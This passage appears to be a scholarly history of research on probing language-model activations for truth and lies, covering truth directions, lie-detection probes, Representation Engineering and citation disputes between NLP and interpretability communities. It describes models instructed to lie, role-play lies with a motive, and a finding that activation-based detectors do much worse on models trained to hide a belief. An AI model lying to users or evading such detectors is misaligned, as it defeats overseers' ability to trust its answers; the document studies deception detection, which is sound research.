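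| Probe trained on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
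| "Likely" text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| "Likely" text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

As in the experiments on attention heads, the difference in means usually has the larger effect, even though the methods classify these statements about equally well.

The bottom row casts doubt on the claim that these are truth directions. A direction learned from text without any factual claims made the 13-billion-parameter model treat false statements as true with an effect of 0.70, compared with 0.26 for the direction learned from "larger" and "smaller". Marks and Tegmark call the result surprising and point to the 0.95 correlation between truth and plausibility in the Spanish statements. But they measured every effect in the table on those statements, so the interventions show that the model responds to the directions, but not whether it responds to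 truth or to plausibility. Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, could have distinguished the two.

In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues removed a property to test whether the model could do without it. Adding a direction instead tests whether the model responds to it, and a model might respond to a direction that it seldom uses on its own. An appendix to *The Geometry of Truth* shows how removal could have worked for truth. It applies a theorem from the LEACE paper that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess once the average activations of all the classes are equal. With only two classes, true and false, projecting out the single direction between their averages is enough.

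Iterative nullspace projection was far more destructive and often removed hundreds of directions. By 2023, researchers could have run a much cleaner version of amnesic probing on truth than Elazar and colleagues could in 2020. Marks and Tegmark had the theorem but describe no such experiment.

### Models instructed to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) did run one, in an appendix to *Localizing Lying in Llama*. They studied LLaMA-2-70b-chat when it was instructed to lie. They took Azaria and Mitchell's statements and kept those that a smaller model classified correctly with high confidence, so that wrong answers were unlikely to come from ignorance. With the right prompts, the model was over 95% accurate when told to be honest and under 5% when told to lie. To score that far below chance, the model has to work out the truth and then reverse it.

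This set-up separates the truth of a statement from the answer the model is about to write. The two match under an honest prompt, so a probe could learn either. Campbell and colleagues trained probes on each attention head under honest prompts and tested them under lying prompts. Some probes in the early and middle layers stayed about 90% accurate. After roughly layer 23, many fell far below chance, some to 10%, apparently because they had learned to detect the coming answer instead of the truth.

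To find where the reversal happens, they copied activations from the honest run into the lying run. Copying the attention outputs of layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then used 50 examples to narrow this down to 46 heads, under 1% of the total. Copying only those heads gave 83% accuracy on the full set of scientific facts. With the same prompts, accuracy on inventions was only 40%, but with another pair of prompts it was 89% or more on all six topics.

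For the erasure test, they used LEACE to remove linear information about truth from five layers at a time and checked whether the model's accuracy changed. Erasing it from most ranges made no noticeable difference. The largest effects came from layers 19 to 23, the range that had stood out in the copying experiment, and from layers 25 to 29.

This experiment is amnesic probing under a different name and with a different algorithm. It lacks the random control, but LEACE disturbs the activations as little as possible, so the control is less necessary than it was with the older algorithm. The many null results are harder to interpret because Campbell and colleagues erased truth only at the last 15 tokens, and they note that some information remained elsewhere. The model may also have recomputed what they removed, as BERT sometimes did when Elazar and colleagues erased a property from an early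 layer.

They say the feature that flips could represent truth, an intention to deceive, the answer token or something nobody can interpret. They also call lying in one word on command a toy scenario. Later work supports their caution. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found that activation-based detectors work on models prompted to lie but do much worse on models trained to hide a belief.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) presents a lie detector that doesn't use the model's activations. It is designed for people who talk to a model that someone else controls. After a suspicious answer, the detector sends the model 48 fixed yes-or-no questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation, and a logistic regression classifies the pattern of replies. Half the questions concern lying, ten are factual, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?", and the other 14 are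 ambiguous or meaningless.

The detector was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell. It almost perfectly separated lies from honest answers on new topics, with an AUROC above 0.99. It scored 0.76 in role-play where the model had a reason to lie but no instruction to, such as when playing a salesman. On answers that flattered the user's mistaken opinion, it first scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. This rose to 0.74 when the detector used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its replies.

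Pacchiardi and colleagues devote a section to spurious correlations. The detector might have been picking up the wording of the instruction to lie, so they tried it on models that had been fine-tuned to lie and received no such instruction. It scored at least 0.94 on four versions of GPT-3. The detector might also have been picking up that a model told to lie once keeps lying when it answers the factual questions. But they found that ambiguous questions, which have no right answer to lie about, also work well, at least when the detector is given the probabilities.

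A further experiment suggests that the detector tracks a tendency to keep lying more than the lie itself. Its output correlated with the chance that the model would lie in its next answers (0.84 to 0.96), and it flagged a prompt that asked for lies even when the model had not yet told one. One of the paper's illustrations is wrongly described as showing that the detector correctly predicted which of two nearly identical prompts would produce more lies. According to the printed figures, the model lied more after the other prompt.

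The classifier's inputs are 48 replies rather than activations, so there was little reason to cite work on probes. Still, these checks, like Belinkov's warning about datasets, concern what besides the intended property could explain the score.

### Citations and venues

The table uses the same grades as before. "Not examined" means there is no finding either way. Each grade applies to the version in that row, which was not compared with earlier or later ones.

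| Paper | Date and version checked | Diagnostic classifiers | Control tasks | Information-theoretic probing | Amnesic probing | Comparable check run | Omission raised in a public review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | April 2023; published version of December 2023, introduction and related work | Absent (Alain and Bengio also absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly: held-out topics, BERT baseline | Not examined |
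| Li and colleagues | June 2023; later revision | Named (Alain and Bengio also named) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes: interventions, with random directions | Not examined |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 2023; not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Yes: negated statements | Not examined |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | September 2023 | Absent (Alain and Bengio also absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Yes: tests for spurious correlations | Not examined |
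| Marks and Tegmark | October 2023; revision with references from 2024 | Absent (Alain and Bengio named) | Absent | Absent | Absent (LEACE cited for a theorem) | Yes: negations, "likely" text, interventions | Not examined |
| Campbell and colleagues | November 2023 | Absent (Alain and Bengio also absent) | Absent | Absent | Absent (LEACE used for the same purpose) | Yes: honest-to-lying transfer, erasure | Not examined |

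Li and colleagues do best at citing the probing literature. In a single sentence, they call the probe a standard tool and cite Alain and Bengio, a 2019 study of BERT by Tenney and colleagues, and Belinkov's review. Their reference list dates the review to 2016, five years too early. The sentence explains what a probe is but does not mention the shortcomings that the review is about.

The grade for Marks and Tegmark is a judgement call. They cite many NLP papers on the internals of language models, including four that Belinkov co-wrote. One of these, Dalvi et al. (2018), analyses individual neurons, and a more generous grader might count it as probing work. But Marks and Tegmark cite it for the idea that features can be directions. They cite only Alain and Bengio for probing itself.

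These papers offer no evidence that authors at an NLP venue knew the probing literature better or had reviewers who did. Azaria and Mitchell published their paper in the Findings of EMNLP, and its related-work section covers hallucination, factual errors in summaries, CCS and datasets of claims, but not probing. Azaria works in a computer science department and Mitchell in a machine learning one. Li and colleagues, the Harvard group that cites the most probing work, present their paper as a way of controlling models. One EMNLP paper can't establish a pattern, but it does show that papers could be published there without discussing probing in their related work.

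A paper's citations are also a poor guide to its experiments. Campbell and colleagues, whose project began in a training programme for alignment engineers, cite none of the older probing papers, yet their experiment is the closest to amnesic probing in the six papers. Campbell and colleagues, Mallen and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark all cite LEACE but not the earlier erasure work it builds on.

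## October 2023 to 2024: representation engineering and the public complaints

In February 2023 Casper criticised his own community for leaving out citations to probing work. The next complaint about a named paper came from an NLP researcher, Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the 2021 review of probing. It concerned *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, October 2023), which presented a general method for finding concepts such as honesty in a language model's activations and using them to change the model's behaviour. Belinkov welcomed the paper but said it ignored about five years of research. Other NLP researchers made similar remarks about newcomers to their field, and in 2024 two of them wrote a history of the split.

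### Reading a concept from activations

The paper has 21 authors, from the Center for AI Safety (a non-profit), several universities and EleutherAI. Four of them also worked on papers about lying and latent knowledge that came out within the next two months. Campbell, Ren and Guo studied LLaMA models instructed to lie, and Mallen studied quirky models.

Zou and colleagues divide representation engineering into representation reading, which finds a direction in the activations that tracks a concept, and representation control, which changes the activations along such a direction. Their basic reading method is linear artificial tomography (LAT), a name they borrowed from brain scanning.

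1. Take a true statement from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and write two prompts for it, one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to be dishonest.
2. Run the model on both versions, cutting the statement off after each token in turn, and store the activation at the last token each time.
3. Subtract the "dishonest" activation from the "honest" one.
4. Apply PCA to the differences. The first principal component is the reading vector *v*.

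In symbols, with *A_i*⁺ and *A_i*⁻ for the two activations in pair *i*,

$$d_i = (-1)^i\left(A_i^+ - A_i^-\right), \qquad \text{score}(x) = v^\top \text{Rep}(x)$$

where the *d_i* go into PCA and Rep(*x*) is the model's activation on a new text *x*.

The factor (−1)^*i* reverses the sign of every second difference. PCA normally subtracts the average before measuring variation, which would remove the average difference between honest and dishonest prompts that the method is meant to capture. Suppose four differences measure 1.9, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0 along the honesty direction. Their variance is only 0.005, so PCA would miss that direction. With alternating signs they become −1.9, 2.1, −2.0 and 2.0, and the variance rises to about 4. When the differences have a large shared part, the first component is therefore close to the plain difference in means, which Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark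 also found useful.

For a concept such as truthfulness or utility (how good a situation is for someone), Zou and colleagues use a single prompt instead of a pair of instructions. They tell the model to consider the amount of the concept in a text, then apply PCA to the differences between its activations for different texts. They say 5 to 128 examples are usually enough.

"Representation Engineering" describes its method as unsupervised, a description that needs some qualification, as it does for CCS. PCA does not use labels, but in the honesty experiment the researchers decide which prompt is the honest one. In the truthfulness experiments, they use labelled examples to choose the layer and to determine which end of the direction means "true".

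### Truthfulness and honesty

The main test of truthfulness uses the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, in which each question has one right answer. The usual method scores a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability. Zou and colleagues also asked the model to rate each answer's truthfulness with one of seven phrases. They compared both scores with LAT, using three different sets of examples to find LAT's direction.

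| Scoring method | LLaMA-2-Chat 7B (%) | LLaMA-2-Chat 13B (%) | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 |
| Model's own rating | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 |
| LAT, 50 science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 |
| LAT, 5 generated examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 |
| LAT, 6 standard examples | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that the models have a consistent internal concept of truthfulness, and that the low scores in the first row are largely due to dishonesty, meaning that the model knowingly contradicts this concept. The second conclusion goes well beyond the results, because the first row measures the probability the model assigns to text, and a popular misconception can be probable text without any dishonesty. Asking the 70-billion-parameter model directly closes most of the gap between the first row and LAT, since its own ratings reach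 59.2%, about 11 points below the best LAT score. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the science questions did slightly worse than the model's own ratings. Only the smallest model has a large gap between its own ratings and its LAT score.

The similar results from three small, unrelated sets of examples are the stronger evidence, because a direction that reflected only a quirk of five examples would be unlikely to do so well on TruthfulQA.

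LAT also beat prompting with examples on average on each of five other question sets. Its lead ranged from 14.1 points to 0.8, and on the set with the smallest lead, the largest model did five points worse with LAT. On six datasets that Burns and colleagues used, LAT averaged 82% and CCS 69% with the same DeBERTa model. Zou and colleagues took the CCS scores from the earlier paper but used their own prompts for LAT and read the activation at the word that names the concept, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point lead comes from the method and how much from the prompts and the choice of token.

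The honesty direction was over 90% accurate at distinguishing held-out examples with an honest instruction from those with a dishonest one. But the statements were the same in both conditions and the prompt contained the instruction, so a direction that detects only which instruction the model received would score just as well. Belinkov's earlier warning that a dataset represents a property imperfectly applies closely here. Pacchiardi and colleagues had tested their own lie detector for the same problem a month before.

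Zou and colleagues also looked at cases without an instruction, in which the model had a reason to lie. In one, the model admits to copying a friend's homework, and in another it denies to the police that it murdered someone. The detector, which adds up the scores from 20 middle layers, showed far more dishonesty in the second case. These cases are illustrations, and the paper does not report an accuracy for them. The detector also responded when the model was only considering a lie, for instance at the words "say that I did better". A similar detector for immorality responded to "use the gun" in harmless text. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this one may not reliably track intent, and they leave a full evaluation of lie detection to later work.

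### Correlation, manipulation and removal

Zou and colleagues say that a good reading score shows only a correlation, and they list three further kinds of test. Manipulation strengthens or suppresses the direction to see whether behaviour changes. Termination removes the direction and measures the loss in performance. Recovery removes the concept altogether, then restores the direction to see whether performance returns. They compare the last two to lesion studies in neuroscience and rescue experiments in genetics, although amnesic probing was a closer precedent for both.

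The fullest use of the scheme is an experiment on utility with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat. The data consist of pairs of short scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. Zou and colleagues compared five ways of finding a direction:

- the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate"
- PCA
- *k*-means clustering
- the difference in means between the better and worse scenarios
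- logistic regression

For the manipulation test, they cut off 250 scenarios midway and had the model continue each one twice, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. They used a separate sentiment classifier to determine which continuation was more positive. For the removal test, they projected the direction out of the activations.

Logistic regression was the most accurate classifier of the five, but its direction had little or no effect on what the model wrote. The direction from "Love" and "Hate" classified well and changed the text, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. PCA and *k*-means had a clear effect in all three tests, and the difference in means did best overall.

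Readers of Elazar and colleagues, or of Li and colleagues, would have recognised the finding about logistic regression. Zou and colleagues also conclude that researchers should test more than correlation. They independently reached this conclusion, which is the central lesson of amnesic probing.

The removal result is harder to interpret because the description of the experiment does not specify whether the accuracy after removal is the model's own or that of a classifier reading its activations. If it is a classifier's, the LEACE theorem explains some of the differences between methods. Removing the difference in means leaves a linear classifier nothing to use, while removing the weights of a logistic regression usually leaves it something. In that case, the accuracy would not show what the model relies on. The five methods also do not include a random direction as a baseline.

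The paper does include such a control elsewhere, in an experiment on memorisation. Zou and colleagues asked a LLaMA-2 model to complete well-known quotations, and found one direction from quotations and another from the openings of famous books. Without intervention, the model reproduced 89.3% of the quotations exactly. Subtracting the two directions cut this to 47.6% and 37.9% respectively, while adding the same vectors with their components shuffled left it at 85.4% and 87.4%. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the intervention did not simply damage the model. These are good controls, and they serve the same purpose as random removal in amnesic probing.

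The paper's most prominent claim is that making a model more honest raised its TruthfulQA score by 18.1 points, but the reading vector contributed little to that gain.

| Method of control | 7B model (%) | 13B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| ActAdd, an earlier method | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |

Adding the reading vector, the direction that LAT finds, gained 3.1 and 6.5 points. The 18.1-point gain came from contrast vectors. To compute one, the model runs on each question twice, once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully. The difference between the two activations is then added as the model answers. This takes over three times as much computation. LoRRA avoids the extra runs by training small additions to the model's weights that move its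 activations in a similar direction. Both methods show that changing activations can improve answers where, according to Zou and colleagues, telling the model to be truthful did not. These results are weaker evidence that one fixed direction represents honesty, because the contrast vector is different for every question.

### What the paper cites

"Representation Engineering" cites the probing literature fairly well compared with most earlier latent-knowledge papers. Its related-work section calls linear probes a common tool, explains in half a sentence what they do, and cites Belinkov's review as well as Alain and Bengio. It also credits Elazar and colleagues with showing that projecting out the directions of linear probes can reduce performance on some tasks.

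The sentence on Elazar and colleagues describes their method but omits their main result, about probe accuracy, which was the obvious one to mention given the utility experiment's findings. The section does not cite control tasks or information-theoretic probing.

| Paper | Date and version checked | Diagnostic classifiers | Control tasks | Information-theoretic probing | Amnesic probing | Comparable check run | Omission raised in a public review |
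|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | October 2023; latest version, related-work section | Named (Alain and Bengio also named) | Absent | Absent | Explained | Yes: manipulation, removal, shuffled directions | Yes: Yonatan Belinkov, 2023 |

Amnesic probing is not graded "used" because Zou and colleagues present their removal test as a lesion study and do not mention Elazar and colleagues when they describe it. A more generous grader might give "used", since the test projects out a direction and looks for a loss of performance. The grades apply only to the latest version of the paper, and the October 2023 version may have cited less of the probing literature.

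### Belinkov's post

In a 2023 Twitter post tagging Zou and Hendrycks, Belinkov said he was excited to see important work on interpreting and controlling language models at the level of representations. But he regretted that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" that others had published on the subject over the previous five years. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) reprint the post with others like it in *Mechanistic?* and say he had in mind direct precedents and improved baselines.

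They do not list the precedents, but some candidates are easy to find. Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to nudge a model's activations in 2018. Belinkov himself co-wrote a 2019 paper called "Identifying and controlling important neurons in neural machine translation". In 2022, Subramani and colleagues published on steering vectors, which are directions that change what a model writes. The related-work section cites none of these. Its citations on steering go back to 2023 work by Turner and colleagues, which first appeared as a series of blog posts.

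"Representation Engineering" drew the complaint even though other papers cited less of the probing literature, probably in part because it was more ambitious. Burns and colleagues offered one method for one problem, while Zou and colleagues announced that they were identifying and characterising an emerging area of research. They describe the neuroscientific view that explains thinking by activity across whole populations of neurons, and write that it "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But linguists had been using probes to study what whole activation vectors represent since about 2016. The claim also overstates Zou and colleagues' own view of the field, since their related-work section credits a long line of research on structure in representations, from word vectors to chess programs.

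The 2025 survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* still lists probing as one established approach to explaining language models and describes representation engineering as a different one, which feeds the network contrasting pairs of inputs and considers activity across many neurons at once. But an ordinary linear probe also reads all the numbers in an activation vector at once. LAT differs from such a probe in how it finds its direction, which is a smaller difference than the survey implies.

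Saphra and Wiegreffe record no reply from Zou and colleagues. The latest version of Zou and colleagues' paper cites Belinkov's review. They may have quietly added the citation in response to his complaint, or it may already have been there when he wrote, in which case he thought one sentence on probing was too little. His wording is consistent with both explanations, since he complained about a lack of engagement and not about a missing reference.

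### The other posts

Belinkov's is the only one of these complaints that can be matched to a particular latent-knowledge paper.

| Author | Year | Content of the post | Paper it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov | 2023 | Important work, but does not engage with earlier research | "Representation Engineering" |
| Jacob Andreas | 2023 | It is "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again" | Not identified |
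| Yoav Artzi | 2023 | An ability of language models is probably not new, and recalls a 2014 paper by Levy and Goldberg | Not identified; the subject is distributional semantics |
| Shauli Ravfogel | 2023 | Some work had been "published in the past" | Not identified |
| Michael Saxon | 2023 | Some people who study language models do not engage with NLP conference papers | None; the subject is a group of people |
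| Tim Davidson | 2024 | Researchers are rediscovering manifolds with unusual topologies | None; the subject is a community |

Andreas's joke comes closest, because it is about probing and dates from the year when most of the early truth probes appeared. But many papers used probes that year, and he wrote "we". Artzi was writing about what one can learn from the contexts in which words appear, and Davidson about the geometry of activations. Nothing in Ravfogel's quoted words connects his remark with the papers on truth directions, although he had helped develop amnesic probing.

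The six posts show that by 2023 several NLP researchers had independently noticed a pattern and were irritated enough to say so in public, but it would be wrong to cite them as six complaints about latent-knowledge research.

### A history of two communities

Naomi Saphra of Harvard and Sarah Wiegreffe of the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington collected the posts to explain the confusion over the term "mechanistic interpretability", which researchers had begun to apply to very different things. In the strictest sense, it means finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. More loosely, it covers any study of a network's internals. Some people use it for any work by a particular community, and others for all research on interpreting AI models. Andreas wrote in 2024 that mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to differ mainly in the authors'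 social network.

According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first community grew out of NLP and was analysing linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016. Its members held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track to its main conference.

The second began in computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for the study of circuits, groups of connected neurons that do a particular job. He wanted to distinguish it from the dominant method in vision, which highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a network's decision. Olah's group moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, and many others followed. Most came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often because they believed that advanced AI could threaten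 human survival and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Their approach was new in vision, but in language its goals and methods continued existing research by people they mostly did not know.

"Representation Engineering" belongs to the mechanistic interpretability community only in the cultural sense, which includes people who came to the subject through AI safety. Zou and colleagues define their approach in opposition to mechanistic interpretability, and argue in an appendix that mechanisms are the wrong level at which to understand complex systems. Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless quote Belinkov's post as an example of frustration with the mechanistic interpretability community.

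Saphra and Wiegreffe also make a scientific criticism. After recounting the early disputes about probing, they write that recent methods for projecting activations onto interpretable directions inherit many of the criticisms of classic probing, "including a lack of causal grounding". They cite Li and colleagues and Marks and Tegmark for supervised probes, and give the sparse autoencoder as an unsupervised example. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

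This is right about probes in general but unfair to the two supervised examples, since both papers tested their directions by intervening on the model. The criticism that a direction might represent something else, such as plausibility, does apply to Marks and Tegmark. Saphra and Wiegreffe's call for causal tests applies better to sparse autoencoders.

Saphra and Wiegreffe give a more telling example of lost credit, involving activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Campbell and colleagues used this technique to find where a model reverses the truth. In a guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, including Belinkov. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both applied it to neural networks in 2020. In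 the same guide, Nanda classed the technique as mechanistic but the 2022 paper as not mechanistic.

### The BlackboxNLP panel

NLP researchers also tried to include mechanistic interpretability researchers in their community. In 2023 Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, posted an invitation for them to submit work to NLP venues even if they disagreed with other approaches to interpretability. The workshop's organisers then invited some of them to a panel at its sixth meeting, held with EMNLP that year, where one of the topics was the divide between the two groups.

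Nanda, who took part in the panel, conceded that his community had begun to publish at general machine learning conferences but had not made the same effort with the specialised NLP tracks and workshops that had similar aims. Part of the reason was that ACL conferences had restricted the posting of preprints around the time of review, which put off people used to sharing results immediately. The ACL has since dropped the restriction. The panel does not seem to have changed habits much. In slides for a talk at the following year's workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that members of the mechanistic community rarely attend NLP conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach".

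### Reasons for the divide

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain with some sympathy why the newcomers kept to themselves. Until mid-2023, this group shared most of its work on LessWrong and a related forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the AI safety community argued against publishing interpretability research at all, because it might help others build dangerous systems. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know the other community existed. The newcomers never met NLP researchers on the forums and may have taken their absence for a lack of interest.

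This is a much better explanation for NLP researchers' neglect of latent knowledge work than for latent knowledge researchers' neglect of the probing literature. An NLP researcher could hardly cite a discussion in a private chat group, but Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov, and Elazar and colleagues had all published in the ordinary way, so researchers who preferred to post on forums could still read their papers.

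Differences in purpose are a better defence. Most early probing papers measured how much grammar a network had learned, and none of those that Belinkov reviewed was about detecting when a model lies. A safety researcher who looked through a few of them for help with deception might reasonably have given up. The defence is weaker for the methods, because a probe's accuracy is just as hard to interpret when the label is "true" as when it is "noun".

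Nanda's own explanation was that the field "feels distinct". In his 2022 guide for newcomers, he declined to give a strict technical definition of mechanistic interpretability and pointed instead to its culture, its taste in research questions and its standards of evidence. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat this as a sign that the label had lost its technical meaning. Nanda's description may still be accurate. People who share a sense of which questions matter will read and cite each other, and the reference lists of the CCS retests fit this pattern. But a feeling of distinctness doesn't justify leaving out earlier work, because readers who had not seen that work would be expected to feel the same way. Popular tutorials probably reinforced this feeling. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that they often start the history of language model research in 2021 or 2022, after most of the probing controls had appeared.

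NLP researchers also stood to gain from the newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with much of the field's recent growth and with findings that excited NLP researchers, such as the discovery that pairs of attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern. Students wanted to work on mechanistic interpretability, and charities had given millions to fund it. By 2024 many NLP researchers had begun to call their own work mechanistic interpretability.

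### How unusual the neglect was

Some of Saphra and Wiegreffe's evidence suggests that the problem was wider than AI safety. Saphra had earlier analysed the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Machine learning researchers were thus paying less attention to NLP than to computer vision two years before Burns and colleagues published CCS. The count is a rough guide, because a conference with many papers on images will have many citations to computer vision research, even if researchers are not neglecting relevant work on language.

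NLP researchers have also sometimes been slow to credit their predecessors. After the word2vec papers of 2013, many in the field became excited about arithmetic with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives something close to "queen". Researchers in distributional semantics had already introduced such methods with older kinds of vectors, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace examples back to 2005.

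These examples make the safety researchers look less unusual, but they do not show how often NLP papers omit relevant work. The right comparison would be to count how many papers from the same years in which NLP researchers train probes cite control tasks or amnesic probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe do not attempt this.

The probing papers were too recent for their age to excuse leaving them out. In October 2023, Hewitt and Liang's paper was four years old, the two information-theoretic papers were three, and *Computational Linguistics* had printed Belinkov's review only the year before, so even someone who cited nothing older than five years could have cited them all. Researchers in a fast-moving field may cite mainly recent papers and forget older ones. If NLP researchers do this too, the complaint would be much weaker for older papers.

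## 2024 to 2026: later truth probes and deception probes

By the end of 2023, researchers could find a direction in a model's activations that separated true statements from false ones, but it often stopped working when the statements changed. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, for example, had failed on statements containing the word "not". From 2024, several groups tested how well such directions carry over to new topics, kinds of sentence and tasks, and they reached opposite conclusions. One group reported that truth is universal, while another concluded that language models encode several distinct notions of truth.

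Two of the groups included people who had built the probing literature. Yonatan Belinkov, who had complained in 2023 that a prominent paper ignored this literature, is the last author of one paper. Shauli Ravfogel, whose algorithm is used in amnesic probing, is the first author of another. If papers omit the older work because their authors don't know it, we would expect these two papers to cite it.

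### Removing the planted words

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to repair CCS. Farquhar and colleagues had shown that adding "Banana" or "Shed" to a film review could make CCS detect the word instead of the review's sentiment. The repair changes only how the researcher normalises the activations:

1. Run the model on both texts of each contrast pair and average the two activations.
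2. Group the pairs whose averages are similar, using an algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
3. Normalise the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately within each group, instead of across the whole dataset.
4. Train CCS or PCA as before.

For a "Yes" text whose pair belongs to group *c*, the third step is

$$\tilde{\phi}(x_i^+) = \frac{\phi(x_i^+) - \mu_c^+}{\sigma_c^+}$$

The method groups the pairs by their averages because both texts in a pair end in the same planted word, so their average shows which word it is. Each pair has one true and one false text, so the average should not show which one is true. The groups therefore separate "Banana" from "Shed" but not true from false, and subtracting each group's mean removes the effect of the word.

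These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B on film reviews:

| Method | Random words, original | Random words, grouped | Alice's opinion, original | Alice's opinion, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 0.94 | | 0.85 | |

Laurito and colleagues normalised the test data in the original way, so the probes had to work without information about the groups. This makes the improvement more convincing, though the supervised probe still performs much better.

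They also found that CCS was less easily distracted than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. With Alice's opinion in the prompt, most of the original CCS probes on Mistral-7B judged the reviews at close to chance, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion. They could not reproduce the result of an earlier experiment on DBpedia passages with any of three models. In their runs, CCS did well with either normalisation.

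Grouping the pairs did not reduce the effect of prompt wording. On common misconceptions, PCA scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.79 with an instruction to interpret each claim literally, whether or not the pairs were grouped. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

### A second direction for "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, returned to supervised probes and explained why a probe trained on statements like "Paris is in France" fails on "Paris is not in France". They approximate the activation *a* of a statement by

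$$a \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for the topic. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction *t_G* points towards the true statements whether or not they are negated. The second direction, *t_P*, also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but it reverses under negation and points towards the false ones.

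Some algebra shows what goes wrong. The gap between true and false statements is 2(*t_G* + *t_P*) for affirmative statements and 2(*t_G* − *t_P*) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns roughly *t_G* + *t_P*. How well it separates negated statements depends on

$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2$$

If the two directions are about equally strong, the probe cannot separate the true statements from the false ones, and if *t_P* is stronger, it gets them backwards. The same formula could explain why Marks and Tegmark saw the directions for statements about cities and for their negations go from opposite to aligned across the layers of one model. This would happen if *t_G* grew stronger relative to *t_P* from layer to layer.

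Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from six topics, each in an affirmative and a negated version. *t_G* separated true from false statements with an AUROC near 1 on topics left out of training. They found no third direction of comparable size when they added statements joined by "and" or "or", or statements translated into German. The same two-dimensional pattern appeared in six models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and "universal" in the paper's title refers mainly to this result.

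Their lie detector projects an activation onto *t_G* and onto a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, then applies logistic regression to the two resulting numbers. They compared it with three older probes, all trained on the same simple statements. They tested the probes on unseen topics and on replies that a Llama model gave in role-play, such as a property agent's answer to a buyer who asks about termites. The role-play scenarios came from Pacchiardi and colleagues, and each had a version with a reason to lie and one without.

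| Probe | Unseen topics (%) | Clear lies and honest replies in role-play (%) | Honest replies despite a reason to lie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 93.9 | 93.8 | 82 |
| Difference in means | 92.2 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6 | 79 | 62 |
| CCS | 84.8 | 73 | 77 |

One of the researchers sorted 208 role-play replies by hand, and the 94% in the abstract is based on only the 104 clearest. Another 63 were too vague or irrelevant to label. On 18 ambiguous lies, the new detector was right 59% of the time and logistic regression 68%. On the clear cases, the simple difference in means was only about three points behind the new detector, so the second direction may matter less for catching lies than for explaining failures on statements containing "not".

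The last column gives the probes' scores on honest replies the model gave when it had a reason to lie. A probe that detected only the reason to lie, and not the lie itself, would call these replies lies and score below 50%. No probe scored that low, but there were only six such replies, because the model nearly always lied when it had a reason to, and Bürger and colleagues advise caution.

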